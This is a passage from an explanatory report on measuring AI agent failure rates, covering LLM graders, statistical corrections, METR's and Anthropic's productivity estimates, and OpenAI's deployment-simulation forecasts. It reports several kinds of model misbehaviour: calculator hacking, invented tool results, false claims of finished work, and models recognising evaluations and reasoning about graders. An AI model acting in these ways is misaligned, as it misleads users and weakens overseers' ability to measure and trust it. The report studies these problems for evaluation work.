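Khullar and colleagues ran simple experiments and didn't test long agent sessions with many turns. The bias also isn't universal. When the models rated other writers' essays on ethical questions, 7 of the 10 were harsher on average if the essay was presented as their own. The size of the bias in a current agent's log is therefore uncertain. The office can still avoid it by giving the transcript to a grader in a new conversation, instead of asking the agent at the end of a run whether it sent the right contract. This costs a little more because the model has to process the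 transcript again.

### Self-preference and real quality

Grading in a new conversation doesn't remove self-preference, a model's tendency to choose its own answers over others. Khullar and colleagues review several studies of it. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this to self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) attributed the preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text they find predictable, including their own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that the preference extends to related models, so a smaller model from the same family isn't an independent grader.

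A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Suppose two models disagree on 100 maths questions, and the first is right on 80 and the second on the other 20. A perfect grader would choose the first model's answer 80 times. If the first model grades the answers and chooses its own 84 times, most of its apparent favouritism is justified.

Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate the two explanations. Khullar and colleagues summarise the result as showing that self-preference caused grading failures disproportionately when the model's own answer was wrong. This is a problem for anyone counting failures, because a small average bias can hide a large effect on the failed runs. Suppose 2% of runs are failures, and a grader passes 30% of other models' failures but 50% of its own model's. The bias raises the overall pass rate by only 0.4 percentage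 points, but the grader misses half of its own model's failures.

A comparison of average scores could easily miss a change of that size. It's better to have the agent's own model and an unrelated model grade the same runs, then compare how many known failures each one catches.

### Correcting the failure rate for the grader's errors

An operator who knows how often the grader is wrong can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. The flagged runs are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

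flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect screening tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a grader with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99% flags 2% of runs, the corrected failure rate is 0.01/0.69, or 1.45%. If the specificity is 98.5% instead, the corrected rate is 0.005/0.685, or 0.73%, about half as high.

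The table shows why, for a log of 10,000 runs in which the grader flags 200 and has a sensitivity of 70%.

| Specificity | False alarms | Failures caught | All failures | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 49 | 151 | 216 | 2.16% |
| 99.0% | 99 | 101 | 145 | 1.45% |
| 98.5% | 149 | 51 | 73 | 0.73% |
| 98.0% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When failures are rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate on the good runs produces about as many flags as the failures do. If the specificity were below 98%, the formula would give a negative failure rate. A negative result is a reason to suspect that the specificity was measured on easier runs than those in the log, although chance can also cause it.

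Sensitivity matters less than specificity here. With a specificity of 99%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% lowers the corrected rate only from 1.69% to 1.27%. Specificity matters much less when failures are common. If the grader flagged 30% of runs, the corrected rate would be 42.0% with a specificity of 99% and 41.6% with 98.5%.

Sometimes the flag rate alone is enough to show that false alarms are rare. Anthropic's monitor blocked one decision in 47,000, so even if every block was a mistake, it wrongly stopped only about 0.002% of decisions. But the block rate doesn't show how many harmful decisions the monitor let through.

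The correction also assumes that the grader performs as well on the log as it did on the runs used to measure it. A grader with 70% sensitivity might catch 95% of failures that come with an error message and almost none like Hall's. If the reviewers who supplied the reference labels read only the transcripts, they missed failures like Hall's too, and the corrected rate leaves those failures out.

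### Uncertainty from the reference labels

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a limited number of reference labels. Suppose the example's 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity came from 40 failures labelled by reviewers, of which the grader flagged 28, and 400 good runs, of which it flagged 4. An operator who treated these figures as exact would allow only for chance variation in the 200 flags, and would report a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 1.05% to 1.85%. Allowing for chance variation in the labels too widens the interval to between zero and about 2.9%.

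The specificity estimate, which is based on four false alarms, contributes nearly 90% of the variance. Reviewers would need to label about 9,500 good runs, nearly the whole log, to know the false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points.

A plain audit would give a narrower interval than the corrected estimate for the same number of labels. If reviewers ignored the grader and checked 440 runs chosen at random, the 95% interval around a rate of 1.45% would run from about 0.3% to 2.6%. To find 40 failures for measuring the grader's sensitivity, reviewers would also have to check about 2,760 randomly chosen runs.

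For rare failures, correcting the grader's count is often a poor use of reviewers' time. This correction is more useful when failures are common or when the operator can reuse one large set of labels for many similar logs. Otherwise, the grader can be more useful for helping to choose which runs people review.

### Drawing the sample and weighting it back

Jarmak shows why a random sample can be a bad test of a grader. In an invented stream, 950 of every 1,000 items are routine passes, 30 are borderline and 20 are clear defects. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. A stratified sample takes a fixed number from each group, such as 40 routine passes, 40 borderline cases and 40 defects. The operator then weights each group's results by its actual share of the stream.

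In a new log, nobody knows yet which runs are the defects. The operator has to form the groups from something the log already records, such as the kind of task, the grader's score or its verdict. In the log of 10,000 runs, reviewers might check 100 of the 200 flagged runs and 400 of the 9,800 passed ones. Suppose they find 50 failures in the first group and 2 in the second. Each flagged run in the sample represents 2 runs in the log, and each passed run represents 24.5:

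50 × 2 + 2 × 24.5 = 149 failures, or about 1.5%

The weights matter just as much for measuring the grader. In the sample, the grader flagged 50 of 52 failures and passed 398 of 448 good runs.

| | Unweighted sample | Weighted to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 67% |
| Specificity | 89% | 99% |

The unweighted figures make the grader look very good at catching failures and poor at passing good runs, because reviewers deliberately looked at so many flagged runs. Jarmak notes that the proportion of defects in a sample doesn't change sensitivity or specificity. That is true when the operator samples by the real outcome, but not when they sample by the grader's verdict, as here.

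Most of the uncertainty comes from the passed runs. With 2 failures in the 400 reviewed, the total among all 9,800 could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 175. Extra reviews should therefore go mostly to passed runs, although reviewers will find this tedious because nearly all of those runs are fine.

A single wrong label in this group also has a large effect. If a reviewer mistakes one of the 398 good runs for a failure, the estimated number of failures rises by about 25. It is worth having a second person check every failure found among the passed runs and a random selection of the successes, because rechecking the failures alone can only lower the estimate.

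The labelled runs should play no part in building the grader. Jarmak excludes them from the grader's prompts, examples and training data, and from the choice of the score at which it flags a run. Near-copies should be excluded too. If Hall's contract is an example in the grader's prompt, a run with the same contract and a different customer is not a fair test. The operator should repeat the check whenever the grader's model, the instructions or the kind of work changes. When ordinary code can settle a question, such as whether an attachment exists, the operator doesn't need to use a model.

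### Two graders can agree and both be wrong

Reviewers often disagree, so operators commonly have two people label the same runs and report how often their labels match. This rate can overstate how well the reviewers agree, because some matches happen by chance. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and fail 10. They agree on 90% of the items, with 85 passed by both and 5 failed by both. But two graders who each passed 90% of items at random would still agree on about 82%, since both would pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

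Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieve:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.44 is only moderate. If two graders always answer "pass", they agree on 100% of items, but chance agreement is also 100%, so kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

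For human reviewers, a low kappa usually means that the failure definition is unclear. Jarmak cites Cemri and colleagues (2025), whose six annotators worked on their categories until kappa reached 0.88, and only then tested a model as an annotator. Jarmak also describes a project in which Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) first compared models with human labels on 115 cases, where kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 across the models. They then had five models vote on all 1,902 disputed cases. Checking the models against people first is the right order, but 115 cases are too few to show how the models perform on rare kinds of case.

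Even a kappa of 1 doesn't mean the verdicts are correct. In the office's month of 1,000 requests, 36 were real failures, and 30 of those raised no error. Suppose two copies of the same model both flag the 6 failures that raised an error and pass everything else. They agree on every run, with a kappa of 1, and miss 30 of the 36 failures. Adding more copies wouldn't help. Jarmak makes the same point about panels of models, where several can repeat the same nonexistent command and outvote the one with the right answer.

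### METR's estimate of time saved

Grading is harder when the correct answer is something that never happened, such as how long a task would have taken without AI. A researcher at METR tried to estimate this from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. The time savings factor is the estimated time without AI divided by the time people spent with it. For example, if someone spends 3 hours with the agent on work that would otherwise have taken 12, the factor is 4.

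To estimate the time people spent, the researcher counted ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. OpenAI's GPT-4o condensed the transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts, so the grader was not the model that had done the work. The estimated factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

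The author calls these figures a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity, with good reason. GPT-5 tended to mark a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also assessed each transcript separately, so it could count work as finished even if somebody undid it in the next session. People use the agent where they expect it to help, and sometimes for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In one person's sample of eight code changes, work they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Time spent on other work also lowers the overall gain. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done.

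The researcher checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones. The two were usually within a factor of two or three of each other, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But the correlation can't reveal a constant bias. If GPT-5 doubled every estimate, the correlation would still be 0.83, and every time savings factor would be twice as large. In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5 gave a longer time than the person. When several staff members estimated their own savings at the end of the day, all their estimates were also lower than the figures from the transcripts.

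The human estimates are also guesses, so collecting more of them would improve the check but not settle the question. The author proposes comparing the method with a randomised trial, which would randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and record the actual hours for both groups. If GPT-5's estimates from the AI-assisted transcripts matched the measured difference, the method would deserve much more trust.

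Such a trial would have to include the tasks that developers are reluctant to do without AI, which METR's own experiment had trouble with. It should also let people run several agents at once, whereas METR's 2025 trial had developers work on one task at a time. The person with the highest time savings factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Reviewers should also separately check a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 counted as successful, because the researcher didn't test that step directly.

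### Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research

In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), the grader is much closer to the system it grades. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings draw on internal work records, including Slack messages.

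According to Mint, the scale comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which counts as leading, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

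The February figure is some evidence that the grader does not credit Claude indiscriminately. If the method was the same in both months, the grader labelled less than 1% of February's work as led by Claude, so its false-alarm rate on that work must also have been below about 1%. But the work has changed since then. At least 64% of the August work was rated AL3, just below the level that counts as led by Claude. The difference between "large parts of a task" and "most of a task" is a matter of judgement, and the records may not show how closely a person directed the work.

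Suppose the grader labels a tenth of AL3 work as AL4 and makes no other errors. The true share led by Claude would then be about 19% instead of 26%. If it instead labels a tenth of AL4 work below AL4, the true share would be about 29%. Errors of this size wouldn't change the conclusion that Claude's role has grown a great deal, but they matter for measuring the exact level or the speed of the increase.

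To validate the figure, reviewers could sample tasks from each rated level and each kind of work, with extra tasks from AL3 and AL4. Without seeing the model's rating, they would use the original instructions, code history and experiment records to work out who made the main decisions. Two people would label each task independently. The operator could then calculate how often the grader confuses neighbouring levels, and weight the results to represent all of the work. The sample should include tasks that left few written records, because a discussion at a whiteboard is harder for a model to find than a long summary by Claude.

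Asking employees how much Claude did would be a weaker check. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such surveys.

It would also help to grade the February and August records with the same model and instructions, and then again with another developer's model. If the two graders found similar growth, that growth would be less likely to come from habits shared within one model family. The reviewers should also check how the index weights tasks. If Claude mostly leads short tasks, it could lead 26% of tasks but a smaller share of the working hours.

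METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate makes a large role for Claude more believable, but it can't confirm the 26%, because a doubling of speed doesn't correspond to any particular share of work led by AI.

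People are already basing forecasts on the index. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures to plausibly near-full automation by the end of 2027. That date depends on how fast the index rises, so a change in how the grader separates AL3 from AL4 could move the date even if Claude's real role had grown no faster.

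## Comparing forecast failure rates with what happened in operation

The office agent's actual failure rate in operation was 3.6%, higher than the forecast of 2.0%, but its log showed only 0.8%. The testers counted every wrong file as a failure, while the log included only runs that raised an error. An operator who compares the forecast with the logged rate will therefore wrongly conclude that the agent did better than expected.

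An operator can forecast a system's failure rate by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts, extrapolating from tests, or replaying past traffic through the new system. This forecast, or modelled failure rate, is useful only if somebody later compares it with the failure rate in operation, counting failures the same way.

### Multiplying the reliability of each step

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, failures are independent, and nobody can repair a failed step, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 69 steps, the chance of success drops below half. Other assumptions would give different results for the same per-step rate.

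| Assumption about the 20 steps | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| No run has more than one failed step | 80% |
| Failures are independent | 82% |
| Half of the failures come from runs in which every step fails | 90% |
| All of the failures come from runs in which every step fails | 99% |
| Failures are independent, and the agent repairs half of them | 90% |
| Failures are independent, and the agent repairs nine in ten | 98% |

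A shared cause, such as an unreachable folder, can make every step fail in the same run. If one run in 100 has this problem and the others are flawless, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole task. Shared causes have the opposite effect when one model checks another's work, because a shared weakness lets more failures through.

Repairs matter just as much, and an unrepaired error can also make later steps less reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never recovers from errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, about 60% survive.

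These numbers are illustrative, and real recovery rates are uncertain. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents on long tasks seldom recover from their first mistake and rarely detect it. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference. The agent also ran on GPT-4, a much older model.

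Wang and colleagues also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures don't give a recovery rate, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested whether multiplying the success rates of separate tasks predicts how often a chain of those tasks succeeds. They gave 19 models tasks in simulated business software, both separately and in chains of up to 20. For chains of two, the prediction was almost exactly right, at about 84%. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41%, but the models succeeded 74% of the time. These figures leave out two of the eleven full-length sets of tasks, because no model could complete many of their longer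 chains.

One likely reason for the gap is that a model that can handle the early tasks in a set can usually handle the later ones. Another is that the multiplication assumed 20 necessary steps when there were fewer, because the grader checked only the last task in a chain and the earlier results it depended on. Successful runs of the 20-task chains made a median of 14 tool calls, so many of them can't have done all 20 tasks in full.

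*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It suggests that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. The 82% figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for the 20-step task, but the operator should test some complete tasks before publishing that figure.

### Handbook predictions in electronics

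For decades, engineers have predicted how often equipment will fail from the failure rates of its parts, with poor results. The US military handbook MIL-HDBK-217 gives a constant failure rate for each type of electronic part. Engineers multiply it by factors for temperature, quality and environment, then combine the results to get a rate for the equipment. When they extrapolated one edition to a larger memory chip than the edition was designed for, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds.

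*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) compares reliability predictions with results from tests and use. In a 1987 test of military radios, two vendors' models were each predicted to average 2,000 hours between failures, but one averaged 624 hours and the other 51. A third vendor's radio was predicted to average 2,304 hours and averaged 6,903. In a later survey of US defence systems, the predicted time between failures ranged from 1.2 to 218 times the demonstrated time.

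These predictions erred in both directions and ranked products wrongly, so no single correction factor could have fixed them. They were wrong partly because the handbook covered only parts. In two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite, parts caused 22% and 16% of system failures, and design, manufacturing, software and other causes led to the rest. Peter and colleagues favour a rival method and draw on many studies critical of the handbook, so their examples may be worse than average.

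Manufacturers' figures for computer disks were also too optimistic. In *Disk Failures in the Real World*, Schroeder and Gibson (2007) studied about 100,000 disks whose datasheets implied that at most 0.88% would fail each year. Customers commonly replaced 2% to 4% a year, and up to 13% at some sites. Some of the replaced disks may still have worked, but customers had to replace them anyway.

The office could make the same mistake by multiplying the reliabilities of its file search and mail server. Both worked correctly when the agent sent Hall the wrong contract. The failure came from how the office named its files, which isn't a component with a failure rate.

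### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Replaying real work avoids the need to list every part and every way it can fail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT:

1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and remove everything after it.
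2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, count the replies that the grader flags, and record the rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims to have finished work.

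Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that the previous model's rates would continue. The other used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For each category, they fitted a line through three earlier models' test scores and real rates, then used it to predict the new model's rate from its test score.

Extrapolating from three models can produce large errors. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the extrapolation predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, close to the 12.0 that the replay had predicted.

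### How accurate the forecasts were

When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. Each case is one category in one release. The comparison slightly understates how well the challenging prompts did, because three of their six misses were ties. In those three cases, all about extremism, neither the old nor the new model failed any prompts, so the test predicted no change.

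An operator also can't know before release which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 comparable cases, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the challenging prompts did so in 16. The replay's record when it forecast a large change is more useful to an operator. Based on the published rates, it forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those. That is a good record, but the sample is small.

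The replay did less well at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than assuming the previous rate would continue, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The table shows some of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

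| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. The forecast rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. A company that relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but the rate tripled.

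The average score depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The replay's large error on fabricated facts almost exactly offset its success with tool results, and its result on calculator hacking then made its average worse than that of assuming no change. The p-value of 0.66 therefore means that assuming no change is a strong baseline, which any new forecasting method should have to beat, but not that the replay was useless.

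OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. That is close enough for many decisions, but an operator can't tell in advance which forecast will be wrong by a factor of 21.

### When the researchers fixed the forecast

A forecast is most convincing if nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the real rates.

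They then found two errors, both of which had made the replay look better by comparison. One had weakened the challenging-prompts forecast. The other was a copying mistake that gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows the p-value at each stage. A small value is evidence that the replay forecasts better.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against challenging prompts |
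|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The pre-release forecasts didn't clearly beat either competitor. The 0.047 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they say the analysis isn't confirmatory. They published all three versions, so readers can see how much the result depends on the corrections.

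### Errors from the replay and errors from changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live system. For example, the model may run with slightly different settings, or a web search may return different pages. The forecast can also be wrong because people ask the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separate these errors by running another replay after release, in which the new model answers the messages people actually sent it.

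Suppose the office replays last month's requests with a new version of its agent and forecasts a failure rate of 2.0%. After launch, the real rate is 3.6%. The office then replays the new month's requests with the same version and gets 3.0%.

| Comparison | Rates | Error factor | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old requests replayed, new requests replayed | 2.0%, 3.0% | 1.5 | Changed traffic |
| New requests replayed, new requests in real use | 3.0%, 3.6% | 1.2 | Replay environment |
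| Forecast, real rate | 2.0%, 3.6% | 1.8 | Both |

The factors multiply to 1.8, the full error, but they can also cancel. If the forecast and the real rate had both been 2.0% while the replay of new requests gave 1.0%, the forecast would have looked perfect despite two opposite errors, each a factor of two.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the replay and the software that served real users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because the software, unlike what people will ask, is under the company's control.

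Changes in traffic still matter. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled traffic from a long period and now think the most recent traffic would have been better.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of a factor of only 1.2 in a later version of the method. It also compares the new model's replay with a replay of the old model, rather than with the old model's real rates, so that any bias common to both replays cancels out. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the replay and grading process too much. The operator should therefore keep a working copy of the old process until the outcomes are known.

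### Tests that models recognise as tests

Replay also has the advantage of looking more like real use than conventional tests do. To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations and task records to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations. For conventional tests, including programming problems, maths questions and tests for deception, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

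The detector often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Some of its mistakes on real traffic were understandable, since people do test chatbots and ask them for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that they were undergoing an alignment evaluation. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 27% of tests for deceptive scheming, but in none of the ordinary capability tests. A separate monitor flagged reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and 76% of tests that tempted the model to cheat. It also classified the reasoning in those tests as often affecting what the model did.

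If a model passes 3,000 conventional tests without a failure but can recognise nearly all of them as tests, the upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate applies only to situations that look like tests. Another 3,000 tests of the same kind would lower the bound without making it any more relevant to real use.

The error could go in either direction. A model that expects a grader may be more careful than usual, or it may take risks because it believes the task isn't real. The operator could estimate the effect by running the same task in an obvious test format and in a realistic one, then comparing the failure rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

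### Replaying an agent's tool calls

A chat is easy to replay because most of what matters is in the text. An agent also reads files, runs programs and sends messages, and each result affects what it does next. The operator can't let an untested agent repeat these actions on live systems, because it might resend an email to a customer or delete something.

Williams and colleagues addressed this by having a language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the programming agent Codex. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

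To check realism, the researchers showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The simulated one passed as real 11.6% of the time with none of the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

The result is impressive, but the judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so they may have reflected the same assumptions about what a realistic tool result looks like. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own past work, it misbehaved at close to the real rates, which is more reassuring. The sample included only work for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so the method may do worse where records are less complete.

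The Hall case shows why that state matters. Scan_0412.pdf doesn't appear in the original log, so a simulator working only from the log couldn't produce the signed contract, even if a better agent looked for it. With a copy of the folder as it was that morning, the office could test whether the new version picks the right file.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders usually can't see a company's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and they were right 64% of the time.

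This result is better than expected for conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

WildChat was much less useful for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors in six such categories, including false claims about finished work, were about 37 times as large as in the others. The operator of an office agent would therefore learn little from WildChat.

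Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to recognise some kinds of deception. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for answers that concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

In another test, Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

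### What the replay leaves out

The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats, users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and every conversation with an attached file. If the office used the same filters, it would exclude the Hall request and most of its other document work.

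The replay also generates only one reply and takes the rest of the conversation from the old model, so it can't show how the new model's mistakes affect its later replies. Williams and colleagues report that generating several replies in early experiments didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That may be true for chats, but in a 20-step task an early mistake can affect every step that follows.

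Rare failures are unlikely to appear. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results can help, but only with risks the operator already knows how to look for.

### When the forecast and the outcome share a grader

The most serious limit is that a failure the grader can't detect is missing from both the forecast and the observed rate. This happens because a fair comparison requires the same grader before and after release, as the office's misleading 2.0% and 0.8% show.

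Suppose a model fabricates facts in 100 of every 100,000 replies and the grader recognises 40 of them. A perfect replay will forecast 40, and the same grader will find 40 after release. The forecast will look right, although both figures leave out 60% of the fabrications. If the next model's reasoning is harder to read and the grader recognises only 20 of 100, the forecast and the count after release will both halve. The operator could then announce an improvement even though the true rate of fabrication hasn't changed.

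False alarms cause a similar problem. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000 to both the forecast and the observed rate. Several categories in OpenAI's study had total rates close to or below 10 per 100,000.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same weakness. Williams and colleagues found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic, but their statistical claim depends on the assumption that the search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. The only direct evidence for this is that they found calculator hacking when they applied the search to a replay of GPT-5.1 after the fact. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so finding it is little evidence that the search would detect subtler kinds.

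Agreement between forecast and outcome shows that the replay can predict what the grader will report. To learn the actual error rate in operation, the operator still needs to audit random samples from both the replay and real use. Otherwise the office could forecast a 0.8% error rate, record 0.8%, and never learn about the 30 wrong documents it sent.

### Learning from a gap

When a forecast and an outcome differ, it is tempting to adjust the forecasting method until they match. The following order makes it more likely that the operator will fix the real cause:

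1. **Check that the two figures count the same thing.** They should use the same failure definition, unit, grader and kinds of traffic.
2. **Work out whether chance could explain the gap.** The office's 10 failures in 500 simulated requests and 36 in 1,000 real ones look quite different. But if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten.
3. **Replay the new traffic with the new system.** This separates errors in the replay environment from changes in what people ask. It is worth doing even when the forecast was right, in case two errors cancelled.
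4. **Look at individual runs.** If the environment is at fault, compare replayed and real runs of the same request and find where they first differ. If the traffic changed, compare the task mix and the failure rate for each kind of task.
5. **Have people check the grader on both sets.** A grader that works well on replayed runs may work less well on real ones, for instance because real users follow up with complaints or corrections.
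6. **Change the method, then test it on the next release.** A correction that fits the old outcome may not work again.

OpenAI's harassment forecasts show how an operator might use past errors to correct a new forecast. The forecasts were too low for all three releases, by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. After the first two releases, an operator could have multiplied the third forecast, 36.5 cases per 100,000, by the average of the first two factors and predicted about 68. The actual rate was 63.4, so the correction would have removed most of the error.

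The same approach would have failed for sexual content because the forecast error changed direction between releases. The forecast was too high for GPT-5.1 (65.0 against a real rate of 53.0) and far too low for GPT-5.2 (37.8 against 88.7). The operator would have had to find out what changed between the two releases.

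## Using one log both to improve a system and to score it

Operators read logs mainly to fix things. After the office agent sends Hall an unsigned draft, a developer adds a step that opens each contract and checks for a signature. Hall's request becomes a test that every later version must pass. Within a few months, the office has a collection of old failures that the current agent handles correctly. Publishing the pass rate on these tests as the agent's reliability could be misleading, because the developer wrote the fixes to make them pass.

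### What a perfect pass rate means

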